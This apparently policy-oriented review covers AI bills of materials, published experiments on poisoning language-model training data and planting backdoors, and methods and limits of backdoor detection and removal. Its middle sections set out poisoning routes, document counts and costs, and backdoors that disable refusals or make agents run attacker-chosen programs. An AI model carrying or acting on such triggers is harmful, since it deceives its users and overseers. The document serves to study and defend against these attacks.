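A software bill of materials (SBOM) for the assistant would list the PDF library, the search engine, the packages they depend on, and the packages those depend on. The current baseline for such lists is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the agency published with the NSA and foreign partners on 29 July 2026. It has 17 data fields. Eight identify each component, with details such as its name, version, producer and hash, and nine describe the list itself, including who wrote it and with what tool. These fields apply to AI software too, but CISA did not add any specific to AI.

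The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA, had suggested some in May. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) put 50 elements into seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for the ministry's assistant could include the following, none of which an ordinary SBOM would normally contain:

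- the open-weight model that the vendor started from, and the methods it used to train it further
- each dataset, with its origin, how someone collected and labelled it, and how sensitive it is
- the licences for the model and the data
- the model's known limitations and its results in security tests
- the flow of data to outside services, such as the firm that turns scanned pages into text

The group considered including an AI system's degree of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out, partly because countries may cover autonomy in other rules.

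Two open formats, the Linux Foundation-hosted SPDX and OWASP's CycloneDX, let one organisation's software read another's bill of materials. Both now have fields for models, datasets and their histories. But a field for training data does not oblige anyone to fill it in, and the G7 agencies state that their "minimum elements are not mandatory".

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some G7 elements too vague to compare between suppliers, since one vendor might describe its "security controls" in a line and another in fifty pages. They propose that officials start by considering 21 more basic fields, such as a dataset's name, version and supplier, and let an open working group settle the final set. Friedman led work on SBOMs inside the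 US government for years, so he knows where such lists fail in practice, but he also advocates for them.

Secrecy is a harder problem for bills of materials. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so the fields most relevant to poisoning will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record each gap openly, and CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether they don't know something or are withholding it. A ministry could reasonably treat those two answers differently. It might accept that a volunteer project has lost track of an old dataset, but refuse a vendor that won't disclose a current one.

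A supplier can also sign an AIBOM, which proves who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. For ordinary software, a buyer can scan the delivered program for components missing from the list. No comparable scan recovers a full list of datasets from a model's weights, so the buyer mostly has to rely on the supplier's account of the training data.

### How complete the documentation is

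Erfan and colleagues tested how much the public pages of open-weight models disclose. They collected records of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran an OWASP tool that reads a model's page and files, writes an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in the CycloneDX format, and scores how many fields it could fill. They did not fill any gaps by hand.

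All the required fields were filled in, but they cover only the basic structure of the file and the details needed to identify the model. Information specific to AI was often weak or missing, including limitations, safety risks, environmental impact and even a meaningful description of the model. Earlier work by Pepe and colleagues, which Erfan and colleagues cite, also found little disclosure of the training datasets, biases and licences of models on the site.

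The study has a large sample, but it measures whether information is present, not whether it is correct. The tool may also have missed some facts that publishers explained in ordinary prose. The study left out about 97% of the models on the site because few people had downloaded them, and a vendor that chooses an obscure model may find even less information. The gaps don't show that the models are dangerous, but a ministry that insisted on a full AIBOM would have to reject many popular models or ask their publishers for more information.

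### Asking about the supplier as well as the file

A valid signature is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signed. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) proposes that organisations "Know Your Supplier", much as banks must know their customers. He would apply this to seven kinds of AI data: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, and the application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs) that connect models to other programs. He thinks policymakers have tended to focus on one kind at a time, first the quantity of training data and then the weights, and have left the others exposed.

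One of his examples is a university website that offers datasets for testing AI models. The university may have made the datasets, or it may host them for others, and perhaps anyone can upload a file. If the university signs everything on the site, a buyer can confirm that a file came from there but not who made it. This matters particularly for test data, because an attacker who supplied the test questions could leave out the ones that a poisoned model gets wrong.

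Sherman thinks that established measures such as encryption and access controls deal with many risks to AI data, but he accepts that they do little against poisoned data or backdoors. Knowing the supplier helps only partly with these. It should help a buyer avoid a firm that is influenced by a hostile state or never checks what it passes on, but it helps less against poisoned data that an honest, careful supplier unknowingly collected from the web. Asking about suppliers also takes staff time at every link in the chain, which a large ministry can spare more easily than a small contractor.

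### Stale lists and quick searches

Critics can fairly object that buyers file bills of materials unread, and that each list goes out of date as soon as the product changes. CISA wants a new SBOM with every release and a corrected one when somebody finds a mistake. It admits that for cloud software that changes constantly, so many lists could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. An AI agent that picks its tools while it works is even harder to document, because no list written in advance can fully describe what it is using at any moment.

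Friedman and Leiserson, who support AIBOMs, write that the lists do not by themselves significantly improve a customer's security. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which also supports them, makes a similar point and advises organisations to connect them to vulnerability scanners and security notices. The lists become useful when somebody announces a new vulnerability. At a government technology event on 28 October 2026, Jay Gazlay, who was then running vulnerability management at CISA, urged agencies to require SBOMs from their vendors. MeriTalk reported that SBOMs help security teams find out whether they have the vulnerable software and whether attackers can reach it.

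If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in the PDF library, a ministry with current lists can search them within minutes and find the assistant and every other product that contains the library. Without current lists, it has to write to each vendor and wait. A program can search the lists when needed, which answers the complaint that nobody reads them. The complaint that they are stale still stands, because an old list might omit the library and lead the ministry to think wrongly that a product is unaffected. CISA states that SBOMs significantly improve response times but gives no measurements.

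The same search is less reliable for models. If somebody discovers a backdoor in the open-weight model the assistant is built on, the ministry cannot find the vendor's version by searching for the original's hash, because the vendor's extra training changed the weights. Searching by name may also fail, since publishers reuse and abbreviate names. The ministry needs an accurate lineage record that links the vendor's model to the original.

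If a vendor will not hand over such a record, Friedman and Leiserson suggest a contract that lets the vendor keep the inventory but requires it to assess promptly how any newly found flaw affects its product. Such contracts could start before anyone agrees on a standard AIBOM. The ministry would then depend on the vendor to keep honest records and to answer quickly in an emergency, when all the vendor's other customers would be asking the same question.

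## Experiments in poisoning data and planting backdoors

An outsider who wanted a backdoor in the ministry's assistant could try to plant it through the training data, where no hash or signature would reveal it. The difficulty depends partly on how much text the outsider must supply. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They found that a surprisingly small number of poisoned documents, 250, could backdoor models of four different sizes, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

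### 250 documents in models of four sizes

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the weights whose number is used to describe a model's size. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

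The backdoor was harmless. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the backdoor did not form reliably at any size. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently.

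Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In the new result, the poisoned share was only about 0.00016% for the largest model. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, and the model was trained on 260 billion tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
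|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work. If success depended on the percentage of training data poisoned, the attack would have needed the same 0.0035% as for the smallest model, which is 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents. The threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, but the experiment did not find the exact number, so it may still vary a little with size.

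Doubling the training data doubles an attacker's work if the attack requires poisoning a set percentage of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of documents. A larger dataset also includes more pages where the attacker might place those documents. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% would have to place about 6 million documents of this length, which somebody might well notice, while 250 documents would make up only one token in every 24 million.

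Nobody has shown that 250 documents would work on a dataset of that size, which is nearly 40 times as large as the biggest one in the experiment. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would explain why the extra clean text did not protect them. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what a model learned from the poisoned documents.

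The researchers also checked that the result held for more than gibberish. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why.

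### Poisoning the examples used for fine-tuning

The vendor bought example answers to fine-tune (further train) the ministry's assistant. Outside contractors often write such examples, so an attacker might be able to get an accomplice hired to write them.

Souly and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service. This backdoor was more serious than the one that produced gibberish, because it switched off a safety measure.

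The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies widely with the behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to make a 4-billion-parameter agent secretly call a tool when it saw a trigger. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so the behaviour may not explain the whole difference, but a buyer should not treat 250 as a general safety limit.

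In *SilentCall*, a large set of clean examples did not stop the attack and even helped hide it, because the examples taught the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few clean examples, the agent misbehaved more generally and became easier to catch.

A vendor could try to filter out poisoned examples before training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several automatic filters, including a language model acting as a judge, on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations caught none of the poison, and the best missed more than half. The test covered one kind of attack on mathematical training data, so other poison may be easier to spot.

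### Backdoors after further training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and prefer the answers that people rate highly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

The earlier evidence was mixed. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that a backdoor learned in fine-tuning can survive later safety training, a result that *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes as the most worrying in the field. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned pretraining data instead. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied ordinary post-training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect: they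 made models produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions, or favour a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even with 0.001% of the text poisoned, or about 1 million tokens.

Training on clean data can also disable a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the model behaved much the same with and without the trigger after a further round of training on clean preferences.

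The most serious result so far concerns agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer. They designed the backdoor to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker, which could give the attacker control of the computer.

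In the version that worked best, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after the model's release. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a request if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test requests with the largest agent, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. The measure is relevant to an attacker who can wait while many people use the agent, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor would work on a single attempt. When the trigger was a rare string in material that the agent had to read, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of requests with the largest agent.

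Poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean agents on normal tasks.

This attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data, far more text than the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string, using one run of the 4-billion-parameter model for each amount. Success fell from 20.0% of requests at the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of text therefore produced gibberish reliably in that study but a harmful action only occasionally in this one. Post-training, which only the agents went through, may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues did not try smaller amounts with the more successful trigger.

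### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Commercial models are much larger than any of these, and size helped the attacker in two experiments. In the agent experiment, success rates rose with every increase in size. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, though some of the paper's results came from single runs.

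Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after post-training. They tried to make models favour one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, and again poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. Straight after pretraining, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, favoured the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest, with 1.3 billion, 19.0 points more often. Training the models to follow instructions reduced the effect more in the largest model, to 2.6 points, than in the smallest, where it fell to 7.4.

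These results are compatible. Hu and colleagues planted a command tied to a trigger, which clean post-training would rarely contradict. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, which ordinary training in balanced answers might weaken more easily. The agent experiment used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, so it shows what happens when a larger model is trained on the same poisoned text, but not whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, but they are extrapolating from 4 billion parameters and say that confirming this would take more computing power than they had.

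### Getting poisoned text into a dataset

All these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker would first have to get it there.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that image datasets could be cheap to poison. For $60, the figure that the security agencies quote, an attacker could have bought expired domains holding about 40,000 (0.01%) of the roughly 400 million captioned web images listed in LAION-400M. Even a new dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it was released. Domains holding 0.1% of its images could be bought for less than $1,000, because they had expired during the almost year-long collection process.

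To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each and recorded incoming requests, without sending any images back. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made the trained model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

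Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none. They reported the weakness to the maintainers of ten datasets, and the maintainers of six adopted the recommended checks. This was coordinated disclosure applied to data, although the maintainers could not recall copies already downloaded.

Timed edits to Wikipedia were practical because the site copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out almost exactly when it would copy a given page. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one open training dataset through Wikipedia alone. But Wikipedia is a much smaller part of some newer datasets. Graf and colleagues point out that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text.

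Most training text comes from the rest of the web, and developers discard much of what they collect. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They worked with saved copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the planted comments remained after software had extracted the text from the page.
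- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for quality and language.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need to post on only about 6,300.

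The 250-document threshold may not apply to comments, though. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments work as well as 250 long documents, so an attacker might need many more comments.

An attack's success also depends on the type of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish attack used in the 250-document result, but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about companies. Advertisements failed as a route for poisoning because their content did not appear in the text that crawlers saved. *Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes rewriting as a deliberate defence against poisoning. The rewriting results suggest that this defence would work better against gibberish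 than against fluent false claims.

Some opponents of AI already publish material intended to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers or feed them faulty text and code. The study found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

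The researchers also ran code from one of the tools through a public set of filters. Although 66.5% of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, 93.6% passed, close to the 95.0% for genuine code. With another tool, a trivial formatting change raised the share of text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters mainly checked how a document looked and did not check whether its content was correct. This is firmer public evidence than the agencies gave for their claim that poisoning is already happening, but it shows only that the material reached the datasets, not that it changed any model in use.

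### What a state could do

One reading of this evidence is that any state could poison a model. Writing 250 documents is trivial, and even 190,000 automated posting attempts would be modest for a government that already runs online propaganda campaigns. A state can also publish on its own websites for years. Graf and colleagues add that poison could more easily make up a large part of the text in a language with little material online. That would worry a ministry working in such a language more than one working in English.

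The other reading is that the experiments leave out the hardest parts of a real attack. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their data filters, so an attacker could test poisoned text only against public ones. The attacker would not know whether the text had entered the training data until a model came out, perhaps many months later, and the backdoor would still have to survive post-training that the attacker had never seen. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem was always access to the dataset, not the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

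That advantage depends on how well developers can inspect their training data. Hu and colleagues point out that when so few poisoned documents are enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, and some of their most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the 250-document result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that an attacker could plant a complex scheme for stealing data in a leading model.

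The evidence that poisoning is easy is stronger for crude effects, such as gibberish after a trigger, than for the backdoors a spy would want. A spy might want the ministry's assistant to leave out documents about one shipyard but answer every other question properly. None of these experiments planted that behaviour through the open web. The closest is the agent backdoor, which repeated one fixed command and worked well only with hundreds of thousands of documents.

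The vendor's fine-tuning data would be an easier target. In the fine-tuning experiments, planting a backdoor took between about 90 and 1,000 examples, and an infiltrator at the firm that writes the example answers would not have to get past a web crawler or guess when a snapshot would be taken. If the vendor's fine-tuning is the last training before delivery, no later stage would weaken the backdoor. Unlike with data from the whole web, however, the vendor knows who supplied the examples.

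## Experiments in finding a planted flaw

The ministry never sees most of the data used to train its assistant, but it receives the finished model. Researchers can often detect simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models. Their methods do worse on backdoors that work only some of the time or respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. For certain models, a mathematical proof rules out any practical test for backdoors.

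### Methods of detection

Anyone who holds the training data can filter it with a program that scores each example, by its wording or by the activity it produces inside a model, and removes the outliers. The automatic filters in the crowdsourcing experiment did this poorly. Filtering is mostly a job for the vendor. A buyer without the data has to examine the model itself.

One way to find a planted flaw is trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspected misbehaviour to the input that causes it. For example, to test a model that labels road signs, the tester picks a label, such as "speed limit", and starts with a random patch of pixels. A program alters the patch little by little until placing it on pictures of other signs makes the model give them that label. The tester repeats this for every label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody may have planted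 a trigger for it. The search is harder with text, because a program cannot gradually turn one word into another.

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. One program computes statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and a second program learns from known examples how these statistics differ between clean and backdoored models. This is fast, but it needs a collection of similar models to learn from. It is easier if the tester has the model from before its last round of training and can subtract the old weights from the new. The ministry could do this, since its vendor started with a public model. The subtraction would show only what the vendor changed, so it would not expose a backdoor already in the public model.

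Testers can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes between input and answer. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones by their activations.

Finally, a tester can train several "student" models to copy the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then compare them with the original. The students should learn its normal behaviour but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those inputs, so consistent differences between the students and the original are a warning sign.

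### The intelligence community's tests

The largest public trial of these methods was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

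NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams received some of the models for practice and submitted their backdoor detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran these programs on models the teams had never seen, with no internet connection, so nobody could tune a detector by hand or look up an answer.

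The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Type of model | Trigger inversion (best team in each round) | Weight statistics (one team) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.86 to 0.93 | Not listed |
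| Object detection | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agents trained by reward | 1.00 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Malware and malicious traffic | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | Not listed |

The scores for trigger inversion overstate its overall performance, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which it performed acceptably, which were more than half of the total. Weight analysis worked less well on larger models. A large model with a simple task has many more weights than it needs, so a backdoor's effect can be spread across so many of them that no single change stands out.

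Detectors also raised false alarms throughout the programme. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its data, for example that anything standing on grass is a cow. If a patch of grass then changes the model's answer, the grass behaves like a trigger, though nobody planted it. Many detectors were also sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models, and a detector built for images often failed on text until its makers reworked it.

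The perfect score for language models came from a test of 12 models. Each backdoored model in the test had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector that had scored perfectly did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions from a text, weaker backdoors mattered much less, typically lowering AUC by under 0.05.

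Even an unreliable backdoor could serve an attacker if hundreds of analysts used the assistant every day.

### Scanners for language models

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts won the language-model rounds with a method called BAIT, which searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT gives the model a set of ordinary questions and forces it to begin its answers with a particular word, trying every word in the model's vocabulary in turn. In a backdoored model, the right first word brings out the rest of the planted sentence whatever the question was, while a clean model's continuation depends on the question.

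In the team's own trial on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. It also worked on three commercial models that the team could reach only through OpenAI's service, so a buyer may not always need a model's weights to find a planted flaw.

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, published on 4 February 2026, Microsoft presented another approach as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. It lets the suspect model write freely, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and its attention (the weight it gives to each earlier word).

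According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

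The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

A spy's backdoor in the ministry's assistant might escape both scanners. The trigger could be any question about a certain shipyard, however the analyst worded it. The backdoor would make the assistant leave documents out, so there would be no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call today's largest models "an unsolved security challenge", partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

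### Reading the model's internals

Some newer methods look for traces of the trigger inside the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from the weights of fine-tuned models without running them or knowing whether they had a backdoor. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word or word fragment in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. Both types of model tested were very small by current standards. An attacker who knows the method can train against it. In eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat the statistic, the trigger still ranked first in some part of each model but no longer did so overall.

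Probes did well in TrojAI's language-model round, but their success depended on how the evaluators had planted the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted text came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports AUCs above 0.99 for probes that detected when a model was about to misbehave, including some whose training examples did not contain the trigger. Such probes could monitor a model in use, so they are useful even to a buyer who has failed to find the trigger.

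Being able to detect a trigger inside a model does not necessarily make it possible to block its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, using a tool that splits activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered inputs almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off other features, in the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, did stop it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a similar backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that its signal travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a defence that looked for early signs of French in the middle layers would have missed it.

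### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor need not leave any trace, although all these methods assume that it does. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could secretly sell applicants a way to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

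In the formal version, the model h gives one of two answers, +1 or −1, and the dishonest trainer keeps a secret key. For any input x, the trainer can use the key to compute a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

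Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to plant a flaw. One works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. In effect, the altered model checks whether tiny details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, so a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input where it differs from the original. The proof does not cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the signature check.

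The other kind stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only simple models. The main example is random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen wave functions and then learns how to combine the results. The dishonest trainer leaves the data and the training procedure unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell these from truly random numbers, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists for those lattice problems, but nobody has proved it. A similar result, based on a different assumption, covers networks with a single hidden layer.

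No one has extended the stronger proof to the kind of language model the ministry's assistant uses. But the proof does show that a clean result from every known test cannot, in general, establish that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors.

An outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples teach the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Consistent with this argument, in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule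 was easy and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a ministry deciding whether to approve a model has none. Kaneko's result would help it more after an attack, when its logs might contain some. Kaneko also claims only to reconstruct the rule for triggers, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

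### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues considered several ways a buyer might disable a backdoor without being able to detect it. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, but this takes considerable resources and suits only a buyer who already knows exactly how to train the model. The buyer could train the model a little further, but this doesn't remove the signature backdoors. The buyer could also add random noise to each input, which would scramble the last digits of the loan amount. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

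Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor. The user does this by not showing the model the input that the attacker prepared. Suppose the correct answer is proportional to the input. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. A trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. The method works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one for deciding which documents about a shipyard an analyst should see.

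For models without such a structure, engineers fall back on retraining them, pruning them, or training fresh copies on their clean answers. TrojAI scored these repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success they removed by the share of normal performance they kept. A repair that cut a trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

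In a results table from December 2024, the best entry for language models scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs. Another team reduced this to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely remains an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* is somewhat more hopeful and cites a newer form of training that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

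### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a scanner catches 99% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which is better than anyone has shown for large language models. If one model in 10,000 has been tampered with, a million models include 100 tampered ones, and the scanner catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

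The result depends heavily on how common tampering is, and nobody knows the true figure:

| Share of models tampered with | Tampered models caught, per million scanned | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

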